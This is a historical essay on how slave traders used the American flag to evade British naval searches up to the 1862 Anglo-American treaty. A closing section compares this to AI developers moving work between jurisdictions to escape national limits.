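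Theodore Sedgwick, a federal prosecutor in New York, explained how traders avoided leaving evidence. They stopped carrying manacles, and their crews built the slave deck at sea. Some ships loaded their water casks only after customs officers had cleared them to leave. Others went to another port first, so that the sailors could honestly say they had not known they were going to Africa.

### Naturalised owners

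Commodore Thomas Crabbe, who commanded the American squadron off Africa, reported in 1857 that most slave ships under the American flag came from New York and belonged to foreigners. He wrote that these owners obtained the right to use the flag "by a short residence in our country". Some Portuguese owners became citizens and owned ships in their own names. Their ships' papers were valid, so a British officer who read them would have found nothing wrong.

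Other traders concealed their ownership by registering ships in their captains' names. In 1857 a British naval officer described how a New Orleans firm working for Cuban buyers chose a master, preferably a naturalised citizen, and gave him money to buy a ship and register it as his own. Frederick Drinkwater, a captain from Portland, was the nominal owner of five ships that landed captives in Cuba in 1857 and 1858. The American vice-consul in Havana noted that Drinkwater was then working for a Spanish slave trader, Antonio Cabarga.

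A naturalised captain was also harder to convict. The piracy act of 1820 required either an American defendant or an American ship, and a defence lawyer could dispute both. In 1854 the *Julia Moulton* sailed from New York, took 660 people aboard south of the Congo and landed its captives in Cuba. John McKeon, Sedgwick's predecessor, had the captain, James Smith, arrested. Smith's lawyer argued that his client was a German named Schmidt and that the ship belonged to a Portuguese man. The act prescribed death, but Smith was sentenced to two years in prison and a $1,000 fine.

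In 1858 the *Haidee*, another ship from New York, took on 1,145 captives and landed the 903 who survived. The mate and some of the crew then sank it off Long Island. The authorities arrested them, but all were foreigners, and the prosecution could not prove that an American owned the ship. A slaver could thus pass as American when a British officer met it, even though a court might later treat it as foreign.

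César de la Figanière, Portugal's consul general in New York, and his brother William were partners of the slave trader Cunha Reis in a merchant house. The firm sent the *North Hand* to the Cape Verde Islands with food for famine relief, and British officers reported that the ship then landed captives in Cuba. William replied that the firm was no more responsible than it would be for "a murder in an office it had once occupied". Marques finds no evidence against the brothers beyond their partnership with Cunha Reis. Portugal dismissed the consul, and his successor gave the British information about suspected slavers.

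### Cuban voyages by flag and port

Marques estimated how many voyages left for Africa under each flag, and from which ports:

| | 1851–1854 | 1855–1858 |
|---|---|---|
| All voyages | 97 | 90 |
| Under the Spanish flag | 57 | 25 |
| Under the Portuguese flag | 20 | 4 |
| Under the American flag | 20 | 61 |
| From Cuba and the rest of the Caribbean | 56 | 39 |
| From the United States | 30 | 51 |
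| From Brazil or Europe | 11 | 0 |
| Captives embarked by ships that left under the American flag | 10,528 | 33,134 |

The estimates rest on small samples, 100 voyages for the flags and 58 for the ports. Like the Havana lists of the 1830s, the flag estimates cover only the flag a ship flew when it left for Africa. Even so, the American flag's share of voyages rose from about a fifth to two thirds in a few years, which is too large a change to be an accident of the sample.

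Along with British patrols, a crackdown in Cuba made New York more attractive to slave traders. In 1854 Juan de la Pezuela, the captain general of Cuba, seized newly landed captives even on the plantations. Spanish-flag voyages and departures from Cuba both fell sharply. Smith of the *Julia Moulton* said that Pezuela would have stopped the trade altogether if he had kept his post.

American yards supplied even more of the ships. Marques estimates, from 89 voyages with a known place of construction, that 313 of 353 voyages between 1851 and 1866, or 89 per cent, used American-built ships. Spanish yards built the ships for 20 voyages, English yards for 12, and Portuguese and central African builders for four each. The share of American-built ships is weaker evidence of a special American role than the figures for flags, because American-built ships also dominated lawful long-distance trade.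 The money was mostly foreign. In 1859 the British consul in New York knew of ten or twelve principal slave traders there, all Spaniards, Cubans or Portuguese by birth.

### The boardings near Cuba

The British navy had withdrawn many of its ships from Africa during the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856. After the war, the navy resumed its patrols and sent part of the anti-slavery force to Cuba. According to Hansard for 18 June 1858, Palmerston said that Parliament and numerous deputations had asked for this, and that the American government had agreed. Seymour FitzGerald, a junior minister, told the Commons that the Americans had suggested the plan.

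The seas around Cuba were a bad place to look for false flags. FitzGerald explained that merchant ships off Africa were few enough for an officer to pick out the suspicious ones. Cuba, however, lay on a busy American trade route, and a cruiser there met innocent American ships every day. Carlisle points out that steam made the problem worse, because a British steamer could now overtake almost any sailing ship in a calm.

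Palmerston lost office in February 1858, and Lord Malmesbury had just become foreign secretary when the complaints began. Carlisle lists fourteen American ships that the British boarded in 1857 and 1858, five of them in the West Indies. The steamer *Styx* stopped three of these: the *Wm. Chandler*, the *Martha Gilchrist* and the *N.B. Borden*.

The boardings at Sagua la Grande, a port on Cuba's north coast, caused particular anger. A member named Lindsay told the Commons that a British officer and fifteen sailors had reportedly boarded every ship in the harbour, twelve American and one Spanish, inspected the holds and broken into some of the casks (Hansard, 31 May 1858). An American captain said that a British cruiser had fired on him at sea and put a ball into the mainmast near his head. According to reports from Havana, British boats rowed round American ships to watch them load, and cruisers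 then chased the ships out to sea. Malmesbury said that he could not defend such acts if the reports were true (Hansard, 8 June 1858).

Many of the reports were exaggerated. FitzGerald went through a New York newspaper's list of 32 "outrages" and found that one captain had willingly received a British officer, who asked whether his ship needed any help. The man who met incoming ships for the Boston merchants' exchange said that no crew from Cuba thought it had lost any money. But a polite boarding could still be illegal. In one of FitzGerald's own examples, an officer boarded the *Charles F. O'Brien* at Sagua without asking permission. He was civil, but he was in a Spanish harbour and had no right to be on the ship.

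Slave traders encouraged the anger. Machado demanded $80,000 for the seizure of one ship and $50,000 for another, though the British had returned both. American newspapers printed an anonymous story that the British commander who seized the *Lydia Gibbs* had robbed the crew of their clothes and rings. Malmesbury replied that the ship's captain had sold it in Havana and taken $6,000 to sail it to Africa. The *Cortez*, another ship on the newspapers' list of grievances, was probably a slaver too. FitzGerald thought its capture was proper, according to Hansard, and the American vice-consul in Havana connected both ships with Cabarga.

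In Congress, members of all parties protested, and a few wanted to seize British warships in return. Vice-President John Breckinridge found the searches especially offensive because he considered the West Indies an American sea. The government told customs collectors to report every incident and prepared the *Saratoga* and the brig *Dolphin* to reinforce its squadron in the Gulf of Mexico. If one of these warships had found a British officer searching an American merchant ship, its captain might well have fired.

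### Cass's note and the British retreat

Lewis Cass, now secretary of state, had set out the American position on 10 April in a note to Lord Napier, the British minister in Washington. In its most defiant passage, quoted by Carlisle, Cass described a foreign officer boarding a ship, reading its papers and judging its character as something that "cannot be submitted to by any independent nation without injury and dishonor".

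But the note also contained a concession, which FitzGerald read to the Commons. Cass compared a naval officer to a policeman with an arrest warrant, who has to identify the right man at his own risk. A ship under a false flag had no protection. If an officer with good grounds for suspicion boarded a genuine American ship by mistake, behaved properly and left, "no nation would make such an act the subject of serious reclamation". This was close to the rule Story had laid down in *The Marianna Flora*, and not far from the offer Aberdeen had made in 1841, which Cass had spent much of 1842 attacking.

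Malmesbury sent the note to the government's law officers, who agreed unanimously that no right of search or visit existed in peacetime. On 17 June he told the Lords that he had accepted Cass's statement of the law, and FitzGerald repeated this in the Commons the next day. Karl Marx wrote in *The British Government and the Slave-Trade* (1858), an article for the *New-York Tribune*, that Malmesbury had dropped the right of visit altogether for ships under the American flag.

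Hansard records a debate in the Lords on 26 July in which peers were puzzled about what Britain had given up. Lord Lyndhurst, a former lord chancellor, argued that Britain had surrendered nothing, because the right had never existed. He relied on Scott's judgment in *Le Louis*. Aberdeen could not see what Malmesbury had given up either, because he thought his own notes to the American ministers had already settled the matter. Both men thought an officer could still board a ship if he strongly suspected its flag was false, provided Britain paid for his mistakes.

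The main change was in the navy's orders. Malmesbury said that he had suspended the instructions of 1844 and told the cruisers "on that coast", apparently Cuba's, to respect the American flag "under any circumstances". This meant that even a Spanish slaver was safe as long as it flew the American flag. The British government therefore gave up more in practice than Cass's note required.

Some members of Parliament wanted to go further. According to Hansard's *The slave trade resolution*, William Hutt asked the Commons to stop authorising the visit and search of any foreign ship to suppress the slave trade. He argued that force had failed for forty years and had made traders pack captives more tightly, and that only the importing countries could end the trade. Edward Cardwell answered that Hutt had said much the same about Brazil in 1850, just before its trade collapsed. FitzGerald added that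 exports of captives from West Africa had fallen from 135,000 a year to about 15,000. Cardwell's argument was stronger on Brazil, where naval force had helped to change the government's policy. But Britain dared not use the same force against Cuba, so Hutt's point about the importing country was hard to answer there.

### Proposals for checking flags

In Hansard for 17 June 1858, Malmesbury warned that if the American flag covered every crime, "every pirate and slaver on earth will carry it and no other". Lord Brougham pointed out that the American doctrine would also apply to small states. If only a country's own cruisers could check its flag, any pirate could hoist the flag of Monaco, which had no ships, and nobody could question him.

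The British government suggested several ways to check a ship's flag by agreement. Malmesbury mainly wanted all maritime powers to give their officers identical instructions, so that everyone knew what an officer was allowed to do. France was willing to discuss this, but had already ruled out anyone stopping or boarding a French ship. It would accept only certain formalities that did not delay the ship, and Malmesbury admitted that these would reveal very little. Britain also proposed that a warship send a boat alongside, whose crew would ask for the ship's papers to be handed down, so that no foreign officer stepped aboard. According to Carlisle, the United States rejected this too.

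The Americans refused even this mild suggestion, though Cass had promised to consider any. A captain who handed over his papers would still be obeying a foreign officer, which they had always opposed. They also had little reason to bargain, since Britain had suspended its visits before obtaining anything in return. Aberdeen, whose own instructions had taken months to write, doubted that anyone would find a better system.

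None of these plans would have stopped the naturalised traders of New York, who could have handed down perfectly good papers.

### Buchanan's naval effort

President James Buchanan sent far more warships against the slave trade than any earlier president. The Africa Squadron grew from four ships to eight and the Home Squadron, which covered the Caribbean, from five to thirteen, most of them steamers. According to a Dickinson College essay on Buchanan, in 1859 four steamers patrolled off Cuba, where no American ship had been ordered to look for slavers before. Congress voted $75,000 to suppress the trade that March. Howell Cobb, the treasury secretary, told customs collectors in the main ports to refuse clearance when the evidence against a ship was strong.

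Marques counts 20 captures in 1859 and 1860, more than twice the American total for 1851 to 1858. Carlisle, relying on Du Bois, counts 12 ships with more than 3,000 captives aboard. By either count, the navy was capturing slave ships far more often than before.

Enforcement still depended on officials who often lacked proof. Thomas Savage, the vice-consul in Havana, refused papers to suspected slavers in 1858 because he believed, as Wise had in Rio, that Cuba had no lawful trade with Africa. Charles Helm, who took over as consul that autumn, was more cautious about refusing papers. After the captain of one ship Savage had stopped assured Helm that he had never been in the slave trade, Helm cleared the ship.

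In 1860 Helm was "morally convinced" that the *Erie* was going to fetch captives, but he let it sail because everyone connected with the ship would swear that the voyage was lawful. The captain general also suspected the *Erie*, but he said that his customs officers could not detain a foreign ship on a lawful voyage, and he asked the British consul to have a cruiser watch it. Helm was offended and replied that only American warships could stop an American ship. An American warship eventually stopped the *Erie* off Africa and captured its master, Nathaniel Gordon.

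### Did the retreat help the traders?

Recorded voyages under the American flag took 6,438 captives from Africa in 1857 and at least 11,070 in 1858, while those under the Spanish flag took fewer than 2,000 each year. Marques attributes the increase to the British retreat. This can be only part of the explanation, because the British did not stand down until the middle of 1858 and the American flag already had a large lead in 1857. The boardings near Cuba had also not been very effective. Malmesbury called it a mistake to send the squadron there, since it met slavers on their way to Africa, before they had any captives aboard.

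The retreat also made it easier for Americans to act against the trade. Marques notes that Republicans could now demand enforcement without looking like British agents. Buchanan's measures answered their criticism and improved relations with Britain. In August 1858 the *Dolphin*, which the government had fitted out because of the British boardings, captured the slaver *Echo* off Cuba with more than 400 captives aboard.

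British searches had been a poor excuse for inaction, since the United States could have sent more warships earlier. Domestic politics also pushed Buchanan to act, and might have forced him to do so regardless of what the British did. In late 1858 a Georgia slaveholder's ship, the *Wanderer*, landed 303 captives in that state. Charleston juries convicted nobody in the *Echo* case, and Northern newspapers made both cases a national scandal.

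The traders probably gained more from the British retreat than they lost from the American effort it encouraged, at least at first. Most of Buchanan's measures took effect in 1859, a year after the retreat. Landings in Cuba under American colours peaked between 1858 and 1861, although they fell by almost half from 1859 to 1860 as the new patrols became effective.

By then many traders were changing flags again. In February 1860 a newspaper correspondent in Cuba wrote that nearly all the slavers were leaving with Mexican papers. Helm reported that Havana buyers had put several American ships under the Mexican and Chilean flags in 1859. He thought that if these ships used American colours, they hoisted them only at sea. The ships no longer needed a consul's help, and an American warship that met them might find no American papers. A British officer could have exposed the fraud in a few minutes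 by asking for the ship's register, but the government had suspended the instructions for doing so.

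## The treaty of 1862 and the end of the Atlantic slave trade

On 7 April 1862, a year into the Civil War, the United States agreed to let the British navy search American merchant ships for slaves, which American governments had almost always refused to allow since 1818. William Seward, the secretary of state, and Lord Lyons, the British minister in Washington, signed the treaty sixteen days after Seward suggested it. Five years later the slave trade to Cuba, the last branch of the Atlantic trade, was practically over. Slave traders had nearly stopped using New York before the treaty took effect, and the Cuban market was soon failing for other reasons, so *Chained to History* exaggerates when it calls the treaty the trade's "death warrant".

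### Why the United States gave way

Some Republicans had wanted such an agreement before the war. In 1860 Senator Henry Wilson of Massachusetts asked Congress to build five steamers for the African coast and to replace the death penalty for slave traders with life imprisonment, so that juries would convict more readily. He also asked Congress to consider a mutual right of search within 200 miles of Africa. Marques quotes a report from Washington that Democrats liked the first two proposals but doubted the third, because the European navies were so much larger than the American one.

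Before secession, the Senate was very unlikely to approve a search treaty. The Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to vote for a treaty, and in 1860 the fifteen slave states held 30 of the 66 seats. By the spring of 1862, nearly all the senators from the seceding states were gone.

The war also gave the government new reasons to act. The government had recalled the Africa Squadron to blockade southern ports, which broke the Webster–Ashburton Treaty and left nobody on the African coast who could lawfully stop an American slaver. In July 1861 Robert Shufeldt, the consul general in Cuba, asked for power to refuse papers to every American ship leaving the island for Africa, since he had no warships to send after them. Seward also cited the shortage of warships when he wrote to Lyons on 22 March 1862. He said the patrols were inefficient and that the United States had had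 to withdraw ships "to suppress a domestic insurrection".

During the blockade, Union warships stopped and searched neutral merchant ships, many of them British. This was legally consistent with the old American objections to British searches, since the United States was now at war. But it became harder for American politicians to describe a British officer's visit as an insult to the flag.

Lincoln's government also feared that Britain would enter the war on the Confederate side to get southern cotton for its mills. The Federal Judicial Center's *Mixed Slave-Trade Courts, 1862-1870* counts the treaty among the agreements that kept the peace. Wilson's proposal shows that Republicans had other reasons to favour mutual search, but fear of British intervention probably explains some of Seward's haste.

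### The terms

Seward wrote the draft, though he took most of it from a standard British form. His search rules and equipment list are nearly identical to those in Britain's 1841 treaty with Ecuador, printed in the Act of Parliament *11° & 12° Victoriae, cap. CXVI*. He added limits on where ships could be searched and how long the agreement would last. Lyons objected only to the time limit.

Under the *Treaty between United States and Great Britain*, only warships with special instructions could search merchant ships, and each government had to tell the other those warships' names, strength and commanders. An officer needed reasonable grounds for suspicion. As under the French convention of 1831, he had to show his orders and note a fruitless search in the merchant ship's log. He also had to sign a certificate giving his rank, his ship and the purpose of the search.

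The treaty allowed searches in only two zones. The first reached 200 miles out from the coast of Africa, south of the 32nd parallel north, which meets the coast in Morocco. The second reached thirty leagues, or about ninety nautical miles, from Cuba. Neither navy could search in the other country's ports or territorial waters, so Britain gained almost no power off the American coast, which the Senate had removed from the search zone in 1824. Although the zones left out most of the Atlantic crossing, a slaver bound for Cuba had to pass through both. Unlike the French convention, the treaty had no rule allowing a cruiser to continue a chase outside a zone.

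An additional article of 17 February 1863 extended the search zones to waters within thirty leagues of Madagascar, Puerto Rico and San Domingo. Parliament put it into effect that June in the Act *26° & 27° Victoriae, cap. XXXIV*.

The equipment clause listed ten items, as the Quintuple Treaty's did, and put the same burden of proof on the owner. They included an oversized boiler and more rice, maize or manioc flour than the crew could eat, unless the food was on the cargo list. Under these terms, the officers who read the *Quincey*'s papers off Africa in 1849 and left could have looked below deck and seized the ship for its slave deck.

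Captured ships went to mixed courts in New York, Sierra Leone or the Cape of Good Hope. Like the earlier mixed commissions, each court had a judge and an arbitrator from each country. Its decisions could not be appealed. The judges were to decide within twenty days if they could, and within two months unless a party asked for more time. Condemned ships had to be broken up unless one of the governments bought them for its navy, so slave traders could not buy them back.

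The treaty also dealt with complaints that had continued since the boardings of 1839. If a court released a ship and found no slaving equipment, the captor's government had to compensate the owner for losses within a year, with interest at 5 per cent. A table set the daily rate for delay, from £5 for a ship of 100 tons to £15 for one of 300.

The crew of a condemned ship went home for trial under their own country's law. The same rule applied to Americans and Britons whom the other country's navy caught on a third country's slave ship. The Senate had cut such cases from the convention of 1824.

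The government whose warship made the capture had to free the captives and guarantee their liberty. John Quincy Adams had said in 1818 that the federal government could not give such a guarantee, and Congress was still unwilling to settle freed Africans in the United States. Wilson's history *Antislavery Measures of the 37th and 38th Congresses* describes an act of July 1862 that let the president pay for them to go elsewhere. He could arrange for governments with colonies in the West Indies to receive people whom American warships freed, and to employ them for wages for up to five years. Senator King of New York opposed the act as a kind of apprenticeship, but it passed the Senate 30 to 7.

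The treaty was to last ten years, after which either side could end it with a year's notice.

### The Senate's approval

Charles Sumner of Massachusetts, who chaired the Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, spoke for the treaty on 24 April. In the speech, printed in Project Gutenberg's edition of his works, he said that the government could not act against the slave trade while slavery "occupied all the places of power", and that slavery no longer occupied them.

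Sumner then addressed the old fear of impressment. In late 1861 an American warship had taken two Confederate envoys, James Mason and John Slidell, from a British mail steamer, and Britain had demanded and secured their return. Sumner argued that Britain had thereby renounced impressment for good. This was a generous reading, since Britain had complained about the seizure of passengers from one of its ships and had not formally given up its claim to its own sailors. But the quarrel made it much harder for any British government to defend impressment again.

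Sumner also answered Adams's objection that mixed courts were unconstitutional. He said that the Supreme Court already accepted judges with four-year terms in the western territories, and that a British and American commission had settled many claims in London under Jay's Treaty of 1794. The commission is only a partial precedent, because it awarded money, while a mixed court could take away a citizen's ship.

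The Senate approved the treaty without a dissenting vote, though it took no roll call. When Sumner brought the news to Seward at the State Department, Seward asked, with an oath, where the Democrats had been. One of them, Willard Saulsbury of Delaware, said in June that the Senate should not have adopted the treaty and that the government had no power to set up the courts it called for. The bill to create them passed by 34 votes to 4.

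Earl Russell, the British foreign secretary, presented the treaty to the House of Lords. According to Hansard for 20 May 1862, he said that the government had known who was fitting out slavers in New York and had passed the information to its cruisers, but the cruisers could not search the ships because they flew the American flag. He also said that the Americans had recently hanged a slave trader.

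### Nathaniel Gordon and the New York prosecutions

Nathaniel Gordon's ship, the *Erie*, had 897 captives aboard when it was captured in August 1860. He had earlier made slaving voyages to Brazil. Gordon and his mates offered to plead guilty to a lesser offence, but officials indicated that the government would probably still charge them under the piracy act of 1820. When Delafield Smith became federal prosecutor in New York in April 1861, he complained that nobody had prepared the case.

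The first trial ended without a conviction. Smith then sent detectives round the ports of New York and Boston to look for the *Erie*'s sailors, and four of them testified that Gordon was still in command after the captives came aboard. His lawyers said that he was only a passenger, that he was not an American, and that foreigners had bought the ship in Havana. Many captains before him had gone free on such arguments, but the jury found Gordon guilty after twenty minutes.

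Presidents had pardoned at least eight people for slave trading in the previous twenty years, and many respectable citizens asked Lincoln to change Gordon's death sentence to life imprisonment. Lincoln refused in *Stay of Execution for Nathaniel Gordon*, but he postponed the hanging from 7 to 21 February 1862 because the hope of mercy might have kept Gordon from preparing for death. Gordon tried to poison himself in his cell the day before the hanging. He was the only person the United States ever executed for slave trading.

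Gordon's execution probably frightened some captains, but Robert Murray, the federal marshal in New York, had been arresting the city's slave traders since 1861, and judges set bail as high as $10,000. In December 1861 a British informant reported that several leading traders had fled abroad after hearing that they were about to be arrested. They were reacting to the arrests and to Gordon's conviction, since nobody yet knew whether he would hang.

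Murray and Smith relied on laws that Congress had passed decades earlier. Proving a captain's intent was as difficult as in the 1840s, so their success suggests that their predecessors could have done more. They still caught mainly employees. By Marques's count, three quarters of the 207 people American authorities prosecuted between 1839 and 1862 were seamen, mates or captains.

Albert Horn, a New York agent and shipowner, was an exception. His steamer, the *City of Norfolk*, took 987 people aboard at Ouidah, and the 562 who survived were sold in Cuba. In October 1862 a court sentenced him to five years in prison, but Lincoln pardoned him the following May.

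### The American flag after 1862

Marques estimates how many slaving voyages set out for Africa in the last years of the trade, and under which flags:

| | 1859–1862 | 1863–1866 |
|---|---|---|
| All voyages | 143 | 23 |
| Under the American flag | 105 | 5 |
| Under the Spanish flag | 25 | 12 |
| Under the French flag | 2 | 3 |
| Under the Portuguese flag | 1 | 3 |
| Under other flags | 10 | 0 |
| From the United States | 46 | 1 |
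| From Cuba and the rest of the Caribbean | 73 | 3 |
| From Europe | 21 | 19 |
| Captives embarked | 100,138 | 15,569 |
| Captives embarked by ships that left under the American flag | 73,377 | 3,114 |

The number of captives fell by 84 per cent between the two periods, and by 96 per cent on ships that had left under the American flag. These figures cannot isolate the treaty's effect, because the first period includes the seven months of 1862 after the treaty came into force. The 96 per cent figure also depends on a very small count, because Marques found evidence of only three American-flag voyages after 1862, which he scales up to five.

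He thinks the treaty did more than the New York authorities to drive the American flag from the trade. Yet he writes that traders were using the flag much less by the middle of 1862, before the British navy could have made many searches. The prosecutions better explain the change in New York, where almost nobody fitted out slavers after 1861. The treaty mattered more afterward. Traders could have kept buying American ships and fitting them out elsewhere under American papers, as the Havana merchants had in the 1830s, but those papers no longer prevented British officers from searching the hold.

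Some slave traders moved their preparations to Europe. A British informant had predicted that they would buy ships in New York and prepare the voyages in ports such as Liverpool, Lisbon, Cadiz and Marseilles. John Albert Machado, a New York palm-oil merchant and slave trader, reportedly sent eight ships to Spain and Portugal with lawful cargoes, intending to refit them there. American consuls detained seven of them. Slaving voyages from Europe barely declined after 1862, while those from American and Cuban ports almost ceased.

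The notes to Sumner's speech state that the treaty achieved its result "without the capture of a single vessel". But Marques found three slavers that left American ports after 1861, and the British navy captured all of them. The mixed courts never tried a ship, so the captors presumably took these three elsewhere, perhaps because the ships no longer claimed American nationality.

The lack of cases could mean that the treaty frightened traders away from the American flag, or that they had already given it up. Either way, the courts were an expensive precaution. At the salaries in Sumner's bill, the three American judges and three arbitrators cost $12,500 a year. In 1869 Congress asked the president to negotiate an end to the courts. Both governments ratified the agreement in July 1870, according to the UK Parliament's *Convention between Great Britain and the United States*, but the right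 of search remained.

The traders could also use other flags. France still did not let British officers search its ships, and according to an 1863 report, Spaniards were using the French flag because the French squadron was busy elsewhere. Other traders threw away their flags and papers. But ships under all the other flags together embarked only about 12,500 captives from 1863 to 1866, less than half as many as in the previous four years. If losing the American flag had been the traders' only problem, more of them would probably have switched to another one. American ships and papers may have been unusually easy to buy, but this does not explain why voyages by Spanish-flagged ships, which the British navy had been able to search for decades, also fell by half.

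### The Cuban market

Spanish officials in Cuba had also begun to act against the trade. Marques argues that the American Civil War strengthened reformers in the Spanish empire who wanted to end the slave trade to protect slavery. Francisco Serrano, who governed the island from 1859 to 1862, asked Madrid for more patrol ships and for a law making the trade piracy. His successor, Domingo Dulce, went further, and in 1863 deported Antonio Durañona and Francisco Tuero, who were both involved in the trade. At least eight Portuguese traders also had to leave that spring.

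British officials had some doubts about Dulce's sincerity. He complained that the law still barred his officers from searching plantations for new captives. Spain gave them that power only in 1867, when the trade had almost stopped, so the new law cannot have caused its collapse. The deportations came early enough that they could have contributed, and they removed men whom the British navy could never have reached at sea.

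The planters in Cuba had also become unreliable customers. By late 1866 the British commissioner at Luanda, in present-day Angola, believed that only one trader on that coast, a Portuguese named Leivas, was still sending slavers to Cuba. Leivas had lost several ships and was paying to feed captives he could not ship, and the planters refused to pay him a large debt for earlier deliveries. His last known ship, the *Pepito*, was loading captives when the captain heard that a steamer was coming. He took it for a warship and sank his own ship.

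At least one ship landed captives in Cuba in 1866, bringing about 700 people, and at least one more landed captives there in 1867. That June a British commodore reported from Luanda that everyone thought the trade was over because of "the failure of the demand from Cuba". He did not mention the treaty with the United States. But British patrols had helped to ruin Leivas, who could have sought protection under the American flag without the treaty.

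The war contributed to nearly all these changes. It removed the senators who would have blocked a search treaty, gave Seward a reason to please Britain, and persuaded some Spanish officials that the slave trade had become a danger to slavery. The treaty ended the traders' most useful means of evading British patrols, but they were also losing the use of New York and Havana at the time.

### The present law

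Neither government ended the treaty when its ten years were up. The UK Parliament's *Treaty between Great Britain and the United States of America* shows that Britain withdrew only in April 1923. The United States had by then accepted a limited check of ships' papers in the Brussels Act of 1890, which President Benjamin Harrison ratified in January 1892, according to the *General act between the United States of America, and other powers*.

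The main rule today is Article 110 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. It lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas, without a special treaty between the two countries, if there are reasonable grounds to suspect the ship of slave trading. A warship may also board a ship on reasonable suspicion of piracy, illegal broadcasting, having no nationality, or secretly having the same nationality as the warship.

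The officer first checks the ship's documents. If he is still suspicious, he may examine the ship further, a greater power than Aberdeen claimed in 1841. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the owner is entitled to compensation. Under Article 92 of the convention, other states may treat a ship that switches between flags for convenience as having no nationality, which addresses the old trick of carrying two sets of papers.

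The convention's right to board a suspected slave ship does not include the right to seize it and try its crew, as any state may do with a pirate ship. Article 99 instead requires each state to prevent and punish the transport of slaves in ships flying its own flag, and it frees any slave who takes refuge on any ship. An officer who finds captives aboard a properly registered foreign ship therefore generally needs the flag state's consent, or authority under another treaty, before he can seize the ship or arrest the crew.

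## Moving AI development out of reach of a national limit

A merchant ship had one flag state at a time, but several states' laws can apply to one AI project, because the company, its computers and its customers may be in different countries. If a country banned or capped the development of certain AI systems, a developer might arrange the work to fall under the law of whichever state restricted it least, a practice called jurisdictional arbitrage. How much this would weaken the limit depends on which parts of the project can move and which governments keep some power over them afterwards.

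### What can move

Developers train an AI model by having computers process a large amount of data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training the most capable models takes a data centre with many thousands of specialised chips, but the finished weights are only a set of files.

| Part of the project | States whose law can apply | What ties it to a place |
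|---|---|---|
| Company | Where it is incorporated or does business | Shareholders, managers, access to finance |
| Staff | Where they work; also their state of citizenship | Homes, families, visas |
| Data centre | Where it stands | Land, electricity, cooling |
| Operator of the data centre | Where the data centre stands; also the operator's home state | Contracts and equipment |
| Trained model | Wherever someone stores or runs it | Very little |
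| Customers | Where they live | They seldom move for the sake of a product |

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, expects companies to divide AI businesses among countries much as rich people divide hidden fortunes. His example is a firm that wants to sell election misinformation, which its home country forbids. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the algorithm from Ireland, runs it in a leased data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. He compares this to the flags of convenience that Panama and Liberia give to ships. He argues that if owners of huge, easily tracked ships can escape strict rules, owners of software should find it easier still.

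This argument applies better to using AI than to creating it. The firm in the example licenses a model that already exists. Training a leading model takes far more computing than using one, and the building where it happens is harder to move than a ship. Nussbaum conceded in 2023 that the best systems were expensive and belonged to large firms with a lot to lose, though he expected models to become smaller and spread.

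Changing a company's legal home is much easier. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* notes that Tesla and SpaceX moved their incorporation from Delaware to Texas. Companies still need managers, shareholders and access to large markets, but the article predicts that AI will make them less tied to skilled workers, because AI agents can work from any data centre. It adds that laboratory science would still need equipment and people on site. AI research needs less of both, so it could probably move sooner.

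Nussbaum had rules on safety, privacy and consumer protection in mind. Neither he nor Inference Magazine discusses limits on AI systems that might be sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure or pain. Such a limit would face an extra difficulty because scientists have no agreed test for sentience in a machine. A government might allow a system because its advisers sincerely believed it felt nothing. Developers could then move there even though nobody had meant to offer them a haven.

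### The Saudi draft law

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law. It would allow a data centre, or a separate part of one, to operate on Saudi soil under a foreign state's law. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* describes three kinds of hub:

- A private hub would be for a foreign government's own use, with immunities for its staff and premises that the two governments would settle by treaty.
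- An extended hub would let a foreign operator host data and services under its own country's law. This would also need a treaty, and the foreign government would have to guarantee that the operator obeyed the relevant rules.
- A virtual hub would belong to an ordinary service provider, which could place a customer's software and data under the law and courts of another country.

The third kind would be open to the most companies, but the provider could choose only the law of a country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated. If a company's home country banned certain AI systems, the ban would still apply to the company's software in Saudi Arabia. According to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), courts in the customer's country could issue binding orders about the data, and Saudi authorities would help to enforce them. The draft would therefore strengthen the home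 country's limit on such a company.

The effect would be different for a company from a country without a ban. If Saudi Arabia later adopted a ban, parts of its data centres might still be under the law of a country that had not. The Saudi government would keep the power to act against anything that could harm the Kingdom or another state, and its Council of Ministers could end any arrangement in order to protect safety, national security or sovereignty. It is doubtful whether creating a sentient system would count as harm to a state, since the possible victim is the system.

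CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* reports that the government had still not enacted the draft in May 2026, and that the text does not regulate AI models despite its title. Foreign companies are building in Saudi Arabia anyway. Amazon's cloud business planned to open its first Saudi data centres in December 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). Ordinary Saudi law will apply to these data centres, but the United States can also regulate Amazon.

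### Data centres in orbit

In early 2026 SpaceX, which had recently merged with the AI developer xAI, proposed a network of one million solar-powered satellites for computing. In JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), Vishal Sharma calls such satellites "Legal Ghost Ships" that no democratic government could audit.

That exaggerates the gap in the law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and states must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. SpaceX is an American company and filed its proposal with an American regulator, so an American ban on certain AI systems could apply to its satellites as easily as to its buildings.

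Sharma has a better case when he considers other countries. The treaty does not oblige the United States to enforce foreign privacy laws, and a court in India or Europe could not seize a server in orbit, though it could not seize one in Texas either. Orbit would add a new problem mainly if companies could register satellites in a permissive state. Space law allows only a launching state to register a satellite, meaning a state that launches it, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. That leaves companies some choice, though very few countries could launch nearly as many satellites as SpaceX proposed.

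### New York and Texas

Two American states restricted new data centres in the summer of 2026. Their governors were worried about electricity, water and the effect on neighbours, and neither state limited AI itself. A company that could not build in New York could train its model elsewhere and sell it to New Yorkers. Still, the two cases provide early evidence of how the industry responds when a government stops construction.

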